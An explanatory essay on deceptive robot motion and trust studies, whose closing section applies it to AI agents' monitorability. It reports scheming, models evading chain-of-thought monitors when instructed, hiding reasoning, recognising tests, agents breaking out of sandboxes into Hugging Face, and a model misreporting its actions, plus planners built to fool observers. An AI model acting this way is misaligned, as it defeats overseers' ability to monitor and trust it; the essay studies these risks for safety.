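In the first round, the decoy path fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled only about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path produced significantly more wrong guesses than the decoy. Across all six rounds, the two did not differ significantly. Dragan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people and rounds, and note that the decoy became steadily less effective. An average over all the rounds also hides this kind of change, because the decoy's early successes offset its later failures.

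The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong answers overall than either of the others. Some of this difference comes from its schedule, in which the robot lied in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and told the truth in rounds 3 and 5. From the schedule alone, someone who trusted every signal would have been wrong in four of the six rounds, or 67 per cent. Because the first round is always a lie, the strategy produces 3.5 lies in six rounds on average, but the effect of that first lie shrinks as the game gets longer.

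In the sixth round, people who had seen a mixture of truth and lies still tended to choose the goal that the disc signalled, while those who had seen only lies had largely stopped doing so. Two honest rounds seem to have been enough to keep people trusting the signal. Dragan and colleagues expect trust to fall to about half over a longer series, at which point the mixed strategy would be indistinguishable from the ambiguous one.

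### Twenty rounds

Ayub and colleagues object that the 2015 study used six fixed paths, so a person who played again would not be fooled. In each round, their simulated robot chose one of four strategies: decoy, switching, ambiguous, or the direct path to the true target. The direct path is honest, but it starts like the decoy path, so they expected it to mislead people who had learned to look out for decoys. Each of the three deceptive strategies also had a variant in which the robot doubled back to the other target at the last moment.

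They divided their 60 students into two equal groups, and each student watched 20 rounds while moving the slider described earlier. For one group, the robot picked each strategy with equal probability every time. For the other, an adaptive method lowered a strategy's probability after the robot used it and raised the probabilities of strategies it had used less.

The two methods misled people about equally for the first four rounds. From the fifth round on, the adaptive method produced significantly larger errors because those in the other group had fallen. The adaptive method's average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 for all 20 rounds and differed significantly from 0.5 only in the first. The robot was keeping people at chance level, not giving them a lasting false belief, since 0.5 is also the error of someone who leaves the slider in the middle. This is roughly what the game predicts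 when watchers have learned to expect tricks.

It is less obvious why the purely random robot did worse, since independent random choices are the hardest to predict. Ayub and colleagues note that random choice often repeats a strategy, and they think people do not fall for the same trick twice in a row. In simulations of 20 rounds, the adaptive method also used the four strategies more evenly, with an entropy of 1.98 out of a possible 2, against 1.79 for random choice. But a careful watcher can partly predict a robot that avoids repeating itself, even if it uses all the strategies evenly. The students may not have had enough rounds to learn to do this.

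Research on sport suggests that people adjust to how often a particular opponent fakes. In *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024) showed 34 sports students photographs of three players passing a ball left or right. In a fake, the player's head turned the opposite way from the pass. One player faked 20 per cent of the time, another 50 and the third 80, and the students knew these rates in advance. They had to press a key as fast as possible to indicate the direction of the pass.

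Fakes by the player who rarely faked slowed the students' responses from 332 to 349 milliseconds. Across all three players, the average response time was the same for fakes and honest passes, so the students must have responded slightly faster to fakes than to honest passes from the other two players on average. This loosely resembles the table of suspicion, where a high rate of lying reverses the signal. However, the students could see the pass itself and only had to ignore the player's head, whereas someone watching a robot has to infer a goal it hasn't reached.

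Güldenpenning and colleagues favour a memory-based explanation for much of the effect. A turn of the head seems to bring back the response the student made the last time a head turned that way, rather than prompting a calculation of rates. A fake would then do the most harm when the player repeats a head movement but passes in the other direction. If people watch robots in a similar way, the order of truths and lies could matter as much as their frequency.

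### An observer that learns from every route

A computer observer can go through many more rounds than a volunteer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, 2026) simulated an agent travelling across grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest shortest routes. In each of 400 rounds, it received the first 40 to 60 per cent of the agent's route and estimated the probability of each goal. It was then trained on the whole route and the true goal. The agent received the observer's estimate after each round, so it could adapt too.

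Cao and colleagues compared an honest agent with four deceptive ones across 100 runs. Two of the deceptive agents used methods from earlier work, including the ambiguity method from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*. That method uses no explicit model of the observer because, the paper argues, a planner tuned to one model is optimal only if the real observer reasons the same way. But its routes hardly change from round to round. They worked well at first, when the observer had seen only honest routes, and lost their effect as it learned to associate them with the true goal. By the last round, the observer identified the goal early in the route.

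A third agent learned from the observer's estimate after every round, but it also became less effective because it was always preparing for the observer it had just faced, which had since updated itself. The fourth, which Cao and colleagues call Deceptive Meta Planning, also used results across pairs of rounds to adjust the starting point for its later learning, to try to anticipate how the observer would change. Its objective rewards the agent when the observer gives the true goal a low probability and spreads its estimate evenly over all five goals, so it favours hiding the true goal over promoting a particular decoy.

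This agent kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout the 400 rounds. Its routes were slightly longer and grew more varied over time. When Cao and colleagues made it revise its starting point after every round instead of every two, it performed about as poorly as the simpler learner.

It is less certain that anticipation explains the advantage. The mathematical argument for it depends on a second-order term that captures how the agent's route affects the observer's next update, but the experiments leave out second-order terms to save computation. It is also unclear from the description of the set-up whether the true goal changed between rounds. If it stayed the same for a whole run, an observer that found out the goal after each round could improve without learning much about deceptive movement.

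In a further test, pirates pursued the agent on a grid with dense random obstacles, always taking the shortest route to the goal the observer considered most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with agents and observers taken from the earlier experiment after 50, 200 and 400 rounds. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience. They caught the anticipating agent least often at each stage, and its capture rate rose more slowly than the others'.

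## How deceptive motion affects trust

People who stop believing a robot's feints have lost some trust in its movement. The studies of repeated deception inferred this loss from people's guesses about where the robot was going. Dragan and colleagues also asked people directly about trust after they played a game against a real robot.

### Stealing the bottle

The robot and the participant competed for two bottles on a table. The participant had to predict which bottle the robot would take and grab it first, and faster grabs scored higher. Each of the 12 participants began with two practice rounds in which the robot reached directly for each bottle once. These rounds showed them that the robot could go straight to either side, without leading them to expect one bottle more than the other. The researchers then shifted the bottles slightly, to leave some doubt about how the robot would move,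 and had it make a decoy reach.

Before and after that round, participants rated the robot on seven-point scales. Their trust in it fell (t(11) = −3.42, p < .01), and their rating of it as an adversary rose (t(11) = 4.60, p < .001), where t is the average change divided by the uncertainty in that average. They also found the robot more engaging (p = .032), but this change was not significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0125 for four ratings. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 of a point, which was not significant even before the correction (p = .11). The paper's closing discussion lists intelligence among the ratings that rose significantly, which contradicts its own analysis.

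With only 12 participants, the size of the fall in trust is very uncertain. The printed statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a third of the measured fall to more than one and a half times it. The study also had no comparison group that played a third honest round, so the fall could partly reflect annoyance at losing. Before collecting the second set of ratings, the researchers seem to have asked participants whether the robot had appeared to go for the other bottle, and that question may itself have suggested a trick.

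Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three others blamed the mechanics of the arm, and one of these thought the robot "had to stretch its arm out". The remaining two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. Dragan and colleagues count these two among the five who saw no intention, because they did not think the robot itself intended to deceive them, though they presumably thought somebody had planned the deception. Earlier studies of robots that cheat at games similarly found that people tend to take cheating for an error unless it is very obvious.

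Trust fell further among participants who saw the deception as intentional than among those who did not, although Dragan and colleagues call this comparison very preliminary because the groups had only seven and five people. Both groups' ratings of the robot as an adversary rose significantly, perhaps because even an accidental feint helps the robot win the bottle. One participant who thought the trick was deliberate still trusted the robot because it had broken no rule. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

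### Teasing with an ice cream cone

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* compared misleading movement with honest movement in a larger study. A robot arm held an imitation ice cream cone at the end of a 55 cm rod. Magnets let a person take the cone and let the rod detach in a collision. A sensor tracked the person's hand, and software predicted where the hand would be 0.15 seconds later.

In the straight handover, the robot offered the cone. In the teasing one, it first ran through five tricks: hopping from side to side, twisting the cone away from the hand, dodging in a large arc, circling away, and waving the cone out of reach. Each person experienced both handovers, in random order. Three groups received teasing of different lengths, and the longest version had four times as many repetitions as the shortest and lasted four times as long. The researchers recruited 91 people but lost one person's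 data to equipment failure, leaving 90.

The effect size in the table is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that the type of handover explains after excluding other sources of variation. By convention, 0.14 or more is a large effect.

| What participants rated | Higher after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's reliability | Straight handover | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Straight handover | 0.36 |
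| Robot's benevolence | Straight handover | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Straight handover | 0.15 |
| Robot's competence | Teasing handover | 0.06 |
| Their own safety | Straight handover | 0.50 |
| Their own competence | Straight handover | 0.62 |
| Challenge | Teasing handover | 0.56 |
| Pleasure | Teasing handover | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Teasing handover | 0.42 |

The first five rows come from a questionnaire that measures trust as several separate judgements. People's confidence in what the robot would do fell more clearly than their opinion of its ethics. They also thought it slightly more skilful, but this increase appeared only when the researchers combined all three groups. A single "trustworthy" scale, like the one in the bottle game, would not show these differences.

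The length of the teasing made no significant difference between the three groups on any measure. People in the longest condition said they would pay more for an ice cream after the teasing (US$9.87) than after the straight handover (US$4.59). But the straight handover was the same for everyone, and the groups' prices for it ranged from US$4.51 to US$8.06. Such noisy answers are weak evidence that people value longer teasing.

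These feints dodge a person's hand rather than hide which of several goals the robot is moving toward, so the study does not test deceptive motion as Dragan and colleagues define it. It is also unclear how much of the fall in trust is due to deception. A robot that keeps pulling the cone back is less reliable at handing things over, even if people consider it honest, and a rod whipping past someone's fingers may feel unsafe even if they can predict it. A control condition with equally lively but non-deceptive movement could have separated these causes. Failing to get the cone does not seem to explain the fall in perceived safety, since participants who failed rated their safety slightly, but not significantly, higher than those who succeeded.

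### When people see a plot

A game with two robots produced much stronger reactions. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. The robots looked like desk lamps. One, the Dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards on a tablet, and the other, the Advisor, recommended a card by pressing a button. The Advisor was right in all ten rounds for half the players. For the other half, it was right nine times and wrong in the last round, which was double or nothing, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same cheerful movement.

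Of the 24 people who received the wrong tip, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews. Sixteen of them said the robots had colluded to deceive them, and two called the tip a mistake. Fifteen of the 20 in this group who discussed robots in general were negative about them, compared with one of 22 in the other group. The group that received the wrong tip also showed more negative attitudes on all three scales of a questionnaire about robots in general, and two of the differences were large (t(46) = 3.7 and 3.6).

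The deceived players also rated the Advisor as less warm and placed the two robots closer together on a diagram of relationships, though these results were weaker. Heimann Saadon and colleagues report p = .05 for both, but the printed t values of 1.8 and 1.9 give p values of about .08 and .06 on the usual two-sided test.

The study had no trust questionnaire, so the evidence about trust comes from remarks in the interviews, such as "I probably would trust robots less after this". The deceived players also lost all their winnings and watched the robots celebrate, which may have angered them as much as the false tip did. Heimann Saadon and colleagues add that the effect may be temporary, because they measured it while people were still upset.

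The robots in this game misled people through advice rather than motion, but the comparison with the bottle game is still useful. When an arm swings left and then goes right, people can find a mechanical explanation, as a quarter of them did in the bottle game. It is harder to explain two robots cheering together at a player's loss that way. The wrong tip also made the Advisor seem less competent, whereas teasing made the ice cream robot seem slightly more competent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people thought a cheating robot more intelligent, and suggest that a sense of betrayal outweighed any admiration for the Advisor. A simpler explanation is that people see a false tip as poor advice and a successful dodge as skill.

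### How mixed the evidence is, and whether trust recovers

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (HRI means human-robot interaction), searched two databases for experiments in which a robot deliberately deceived people. They included only studies that explicitly called the robot's behaviour deceptive and measured its effects on the people deceived. Their searches ended in early 2024 and produced 16 studies. The results ranged from lower trust to better engagement and performance under some conditions. Because the set is small and varied, Esposito and colleagues ask for research on when deception helps before anyone relies on it.

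It's also unclear whether a robot can win trust back. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises experiments in which robots violated people's trust and then apologised, denied fault, explained themselves or made promises. After three violations, none of these repairs fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. In another experiment, repairs significantly affected trust only after the second violation. After an apology, denial or promise, people also had a lower view of a robot's integrity if it was humanlike than if it was machinelike. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan later pooled 22 repair studies and concluded that apologies do not always work (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

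Hindi describes apologies for mistakes. A robot that has deceived someone presumably has a harder task, because its apology comes from the same source as the deception. After a misleading reach, the robot would have to repair trust through its movement, by making a series of honest reaches that people could check against the outcome.

### Whether deceptive motion is a betrayal

Whether a robot should risk this loss of trust is partly an ethical question. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three things a robot can mislead people about:

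- The external world, such as the position of a card.
- Its surface, such as an expression of feeling. Danaher thinks that in most cases this isn't a worrying form of deception.
- Its hidden states. Danaher considers this the most serious kind, describes it as betrayal, and argues that it justifies special protections.

In one example he cites, a robot turns its eyes away from a user while a concealed camera goes on recording.

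Esposito and colleagues count a robot's intentions among its hidden states, so a reach that disguises its goal would be the most serious kind of deception. They also report an objection from Sætra, another writer on robot deception, that people often infer hidden states from what they can see. Deceptive motion relies on this inference. The card game shows a similar difficulty. The Advisor gave a false tip about the external world, which Danaher finds the least interesting case ethically, but players spoke of betrayal because they inferred a secret alliance between the robots.

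"Betrayal" seems too strong a word for a feint in a game. Danaher discusses an account by the ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that explains why. In their view, a speaker deceives by breaking the standing norms of a conversation for an ulterior purpose, and Danaher extends this idea to behaviour. Players in a competitive game expect feints, so a decoy reach breaks no norm. The participant who kept his trust made a similar argument. When a robot passes tools to a colleague in a workshop, people expect its movement to show where it is going, and a decoy reach would break that expectation.

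Other critics fear that robots will draw people into counterfeit relationships. Danaher counts Sharkey and Sharkey and Sherry Turkle among them. This concern fits a companion robot better than a reaching arm, since a feint simulates no affection. Danaher also describes a more relevant objection, that humanlike cues trigger automatic habits of thought and leave people less able to protect themselves. Deceptive motion also exploits an automatic habit, the expectation of efficient movement. People can learn to correct for it, as the repeated games showed, but only if they find out that the robot misled them.

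### Deception for the benefit of the deceived

Shim and Arkin (2016) argue in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* that social robots should deceive people only for those people's own benefit. They compare such deception to placebos, white lies, and rescuers playing down a victim's injuries. Under their rule, a robot shouldn't feint just to win a bottle, although an opponent who enjoys a better game might count as benefiting.

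They tested the idea on 34 people aged 58 to 95, who sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. For half the participants, the gestures were always honest. For the others, the robot gave the happy gesture even for wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes. These movements were therefore deceptive about the person's performance rather than the robot's goal.

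The deceived group reported less frustration (p = .044), less time pressure (p = .009) and less effort (p = .006). They answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, against 6.6 in the honest group, but this difference was not significant (p = .5). With a Bonferroni correction for all six workload ratings, which lowers the threshold to .0083, only the difference in effort remains significant. Shim and Arkin interpret the lower ratings as signs of motivation and engagement. It is equally possible that people who thought they were doing well tried less hard, which would be a poor result in rehabilitation, where the aim is usually to get patients to try harder.

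Participants were close to undecided on whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information if that helps people, averaging 3.24 on a five-point scale. They were somewhat more accepting when the question named a specific context. The benefit to the person deceived, which is meant to justify the lie, is uncertain even in the study designed to demonstrate it. Participants felt better about the task but did not do it any better.

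Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, describe a continuing disagreement between those who consider deception essential to a robot's usefulness and those who consider it a danger to people's psychological integrity. They doubt that anyone could eliminate deception completely, because people readily see human qualities in objects and become attached to them. That argument is weaker for deceptive motion, because a robot's motion may mislead someone by accident, but it is deliberately deceptive only if someone gives the planner a deceptive objective.

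### What EU law would prohibit

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

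A decoy reach in the bottle game meets some of these conditions because it is purposeful and makes people grab the wrong bottle, but losing a bottle is not significant harm. The ice cream robot falls outside the ban for the same reason. A warehouse robot that feinted to one side and led a worker to step into its path would be a much stronger candidate for the ban. Shim and Arkin's robot would probably not be banned as long as its false praise did no serious harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar threshold of harm. This matters for robots that work with older patients.

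The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the battlefield uses that Wagner and Arkin's work suggested. It may also not cover simple planners. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, and lawyers could dispute whether a program that only minimises a hand-written formula does this. In practice, the rule covers harmful deception and leaves most deceptive motion to designers' judgement.

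### Damage or a correct update

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* treats the fall in trust as a trade-off for entertainment. Esposito and colleagues warn of over-trust as well as lost trust. After a robot misleads someone, the evidence suggests that it is a less reliable guide to its own intentions than it seemed.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few observations, can show how large a fall in trust the bottle game might justify. For a participant who starts with no idea how often the robot lies, the estimated chance of a lie is the number of lies seen plus one, divided by the number of rounds seen plus two. This is 25 per cent after two honest practice rounds and 40 per cent after the decoy reach. In the invented layout used earlier, a watcher with this much suspicion who sees the robot swing towards the decoy gives the true goal a probability of 0.40,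 compared with 0.26 before the lie. The watcher should still lean towards the goal that the robot signals, but with much less confidence.

By this standard, the three people who blamed the arm's mechanics were most clearly wrong, since they had seen the same evidence and explained it away. If their trust fell less, as the comparison by perceived intention suggests, a high trust rating after the game reflected a misunderstanding. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would prefer deception that nobody notices, even though it leaves people more mistaken about the robot.

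People can also lower their trust too far. Players in the card game extended their distrust to robots in general, though one bad tip from a robot lamp is little evidence about rescue robots or warehouse arms made by other companies. It's harder to tell whether players in the bottle game overreacted, because the question was whether the robot was trustworthy, with no task specified. Someone who thinks the robot would feint only in competition has reason to doubt its next move in the game, but not to doubt it when it hands them a cup.

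Even when people are right to trust a robot less after it has lied in a game, the robot may then have to work harder to make its honest reaches understood. This also affects a colleague who has only heard about the game. If an apology restored people's trust while the robot kept feinting, they would be worse informed than before, so a successful repair depends on the robot changing how it moves as well as on people reporting more trust in a questionnaire.

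## What a readable intention shows about an AI agent

A person can be confident about a robot's goal and still be wrong, and so can someone watching an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks such as repairing software. Developers want to know what an agent is trying to do before it does any harm. They can watch its actions or read the step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, that many models write as they work. An agent has readable intent if an observer can tell its goal from either of these.

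Deceptive motion is a reason to be cautious about treating readable intent as a safety property. A planner can use the same model of the observer to make either a true goal or a false one easy to read.

### Confidence and accuracy

Legibility depends on both the path and the observer. A path that is clear to one person can mislead another who sees a different part of it, so calling a robot legible is incomplete without saying who is watching and from where.

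*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* scores a decoy strategy with the legibility formula, putting the decoy goal in place of the true one. An observer can't calculate either score, because they don't know which goal to put into the formula. They can only notice how sure they feel, and a good feint makes them as sure as an honest signal does. In the invented layout, the observer was 98 per cent confident at both of the mirror-image positions, but was right at one of them only because the planner had chosen to signal its true goal.

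Honest and dishonest movement can also look identical for a long time. A robot that goes straight to the decoy A and then crosses to its true goal B follows the same path as an efficient robot whose goal is A, until it passes A without stopping. If it swings wide on the way to A, it looks like a helpful robot making its choice of A obvious.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* explains why the wide swing is persuasive. A legible path has to surprise the observer, so that they look for an explanation, and then make sense once they think of the goal. A feint also surprises the observer, but the explanation it suggests is false.

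Apparently harmless intentions are evidence that an agent is safe only if a harmful agent would be less likely to show them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in ten has a harmful aim and that 95 per cent of harmless agents appear harmless. If only 20 per cent of harmful agents appear harmless, an agent that appears harmless has about a 2 per cent chance of having a harmful aim, down from 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of harmful agents appear harmless, the chance falls only to about 9.5 per cent.

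### When readable intent is evidence of safety

Four conditions make it less likely that a harmful agent will pass for a harmless one:

- The agent gains nothing by misleading the observer.
- Nobody has optimised its behaviour against this observer.
- The observer sees enough of what it does.
- Somebody checks the outcome against what the behaviour suggested.

Wagner and Arkin treated conflicting interests as a requirement for deception, and a robot passing a tool to a colleague has no such conflict. An AI agent's training could create one unintentionally. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes OpenAI's work with the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines scheming as pretending to be aligned (to share the developers' aims) while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI expects scheming to emerge when training makes a model trade off competing objectives.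 It compares such a model to a stock trader rewarded for earnings, who may make more by breaking the law and hiding the evidence. If the trader hides it well, outsiders see someone who appears as law-abiding as an honest trader and more successful.

A deceptive planner is designed to optimise against its observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes Adversarial RRT\*, a planner by Nichols and colleagues that is designed for neural-network observers. It trains a separate network to predict what such an observer will infer, and adds a deception score to the cost of each path.

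The same pressure can arise by accident. A manufacturer that tried hundreds of reaches and kept those that made viewers most confident, without checking whether the viewers were right, would be selecting for persuasive rather than honest movement.

Seeing more of an agent's behaviour does not necessarily make an observer's reading of its intention more reliable. With DUBIOUS, the planner for several observers, a robot can sometimes mislead a hostile observer more effectively by staying in view than by staying out of sight. The observer needs to see the point where honest and dishonest behaviour diverge. In a decoy reach, that point is the turn back towards the true goal, so someone who looks away just before it will infer the wrong goal despite having seen most of the movement.

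Checking outcomes can make up for failures of the other three conditions, but only over time. The first decoy fooled everyone who saw it, but players who always saw where the disc ended up learned to discount its feints. Checking outcomes is therefore not enough when a single failure would do too much harm.

### From robots to AI agents

The robot experiments are weak evidence about AI agents, partly because the robots misled people in pursuit of an objective that researchers wrote to reward doing so. The experiments therefore can't show how likely an AI agent is to deceive anyone when nobody has asked it to.

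The robots also had very few possible goals, usually two, and the observer knew what they were. The deception always ended, because everyone could see the robot's real goal once its hand closed on the other bottle.

An AI agent may lack the last two of these safeguards, which makes its intentions harder to read. The observer formula gives no probability to a goal that nobody listed. Suppose the robot in the invented layout is heading for a point at (6, 8), directly behind B. It takes the straight, efficient path through B and makes no attempt to deceive. When it reaches B, the observer is 99.8 per cent sure that B is its goal, but the robot drives on. If the observer had known about the third goal, the formula would have split the probability almost evenly between that goal and B.

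Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug in a program is in a similar position. The agent might be trying to fix the bug or only to make the automated tests pass. Both aims can lead to the same actions for hours and to the same visible result, passing tests. A person can tell the difference by inspecting the program, but that may take longer than fixing the bug.

The user may also depend on the agent to describe what happened, as a person in another room would depend on the robot to say which bottle it had picked up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had or hadn't taken.

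Deception can also take less effort for an AI agent than for a robot. A robot has to travel farther to feint, which limits how often it would do so, while an agent can leave a sentence out of its written reasoning with no extra effort. Leaving reasoning out may be harder in difficult tasks, if the model needs to write out its thinking to complete them.

The comparison therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a clear signal can be false. This follows from what a signal is, so it applies to both a robot's path and an AI agent's written reasoning. The percentages of people the robots fooled and the ranking of strategies do not carry over to AI agents. Tests on AI agents are needed to show whether they mislead their observers, and how often.

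### Written reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Written reasoning is attractive evidence because it can reveal an agent's aim before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

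Later evidence supports the second adjective. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contains.

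The trade publication Forkast puts that control at 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra, and describes the rise as an improvement. But the rise makes the reasoning less useful as evidence, just as other drivers learn less from a driver's glance when the driver can control it.

The overview separates ability from inclination. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and the company concludes that models of this class could do so under adversarial conditions. This is little evidence of whether Astra would try to evade them without being told. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

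But the drop in monitorability doesn't depend on those instructions alone. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes the model's system card (OpenAI's longer technical account) as reporting the drop in its standard evaluations.

OpenAI found no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The argument resembles the one about travel distance. A model that can't hide its reasoning this way has to write out the reasoning for its hardest tasks where monitors can read it. This limit would weaken if models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

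Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by a step in this direction, Astra's use of a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same network layers repeatedly before producing any text. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, which may have worried them more than Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

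Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depend partly on the written reasoning, a weaker monitor could produce the same result. For example, if two models each took 100 bad actions and the monitor caught 80 by the first and 40 by the second, the second would receive half as many flags despite behaving no better.

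### Keeping the reasoning honest

The condition that nobody optimises against the observer also applies to training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to do more of whatever earns a high score, and other AI models often assign the scores. If a grader can read the model's written reasoning and gives low scores for bad intentions, the model can raise its score by dropping the intention or by no longer mentioning it. Developers can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

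OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

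The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for safer training, which include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which helps investigators compare an agent's account with what it did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies later use or release the model.

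Developers can break the rule about graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the written reasoning in some of its training runs. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with several models. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offers reassuring evidence that the exposure in those runs had not damaged monitorability.

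Some of the pressure may remain even if graders never see the reasoning. OpenAI says that monitoring helps it find ways to improve alignment. If developers repeatedly correct the misbehaviour their monitor catches, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. The manufacturer has the same problem with persuasive reaches.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour don't require the model's reasoning to be readable, but a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. DUBIOUS does something similar when it plans one movement for the places a hostile observer can see and another for the rest. OpenAI's alignment researchers say that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests.

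The 2025 work with Apollo Research shows how this complicates a good result. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

Some of the thirtyfold reduction may come from models getting better at recognising tests. To find out how much, researchers check the models' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test. The study notes that its results depend on that reasoning being readable and trustworthy. If a model kept its suspicions out of the text, it would look better behaved and less aware of the test than it was. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines therefore ask developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that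 block further progress.

Evaluations can miss failures that appear in use, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

### Monitoring as one layer

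OpenAI's overview for Astra calls alignment the primary way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. The company monitors Astra whenever outside users run it with tools, even though this takes considerable computing power. It also says the fall in monitorability shows the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the reasoning.

*Managing frontier AI risk* explains how OpenAI combines several layers of safeguards so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on sandboxes (closed computing environments) alone to contain them.

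Several safeguards protect better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same cause defeats both. A model's skill at judging what its observers can see might be such a cause, since it could affect both the reasoning a monitor reads and the behaviour a test measures. A sandbox is different because it limits what the model can do regardless of what anyone believes about its intentions.

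OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. That is sensible, but it means monitoring matters most when the company is least sure that the model has no reason to mislead.

By late 2026, proposals for regulating the AI industry also covered monitorability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

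Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will assess, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

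### The score as an audit

The mathematics of deceptive motion also has a constructive use, because an auditor who looks at a recording afterwards knows the true goal that the observer lacked. To turn the measurement of accidental deception that Dragan and colleagues had in mind into an audit, the auditor compares the recorded path with an efficient one:

excess concealment = average P(true goal) on the efficient path − average P(true goal) on the recorded path

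A result near zero means the robot hid its goal no more than an efficient robot would have. In the invented layout, the true goal's average probability was 0.85 on the direct path and 0.42 on the decoy path through (−2.5, 2), so the excess concealment is 0.43.

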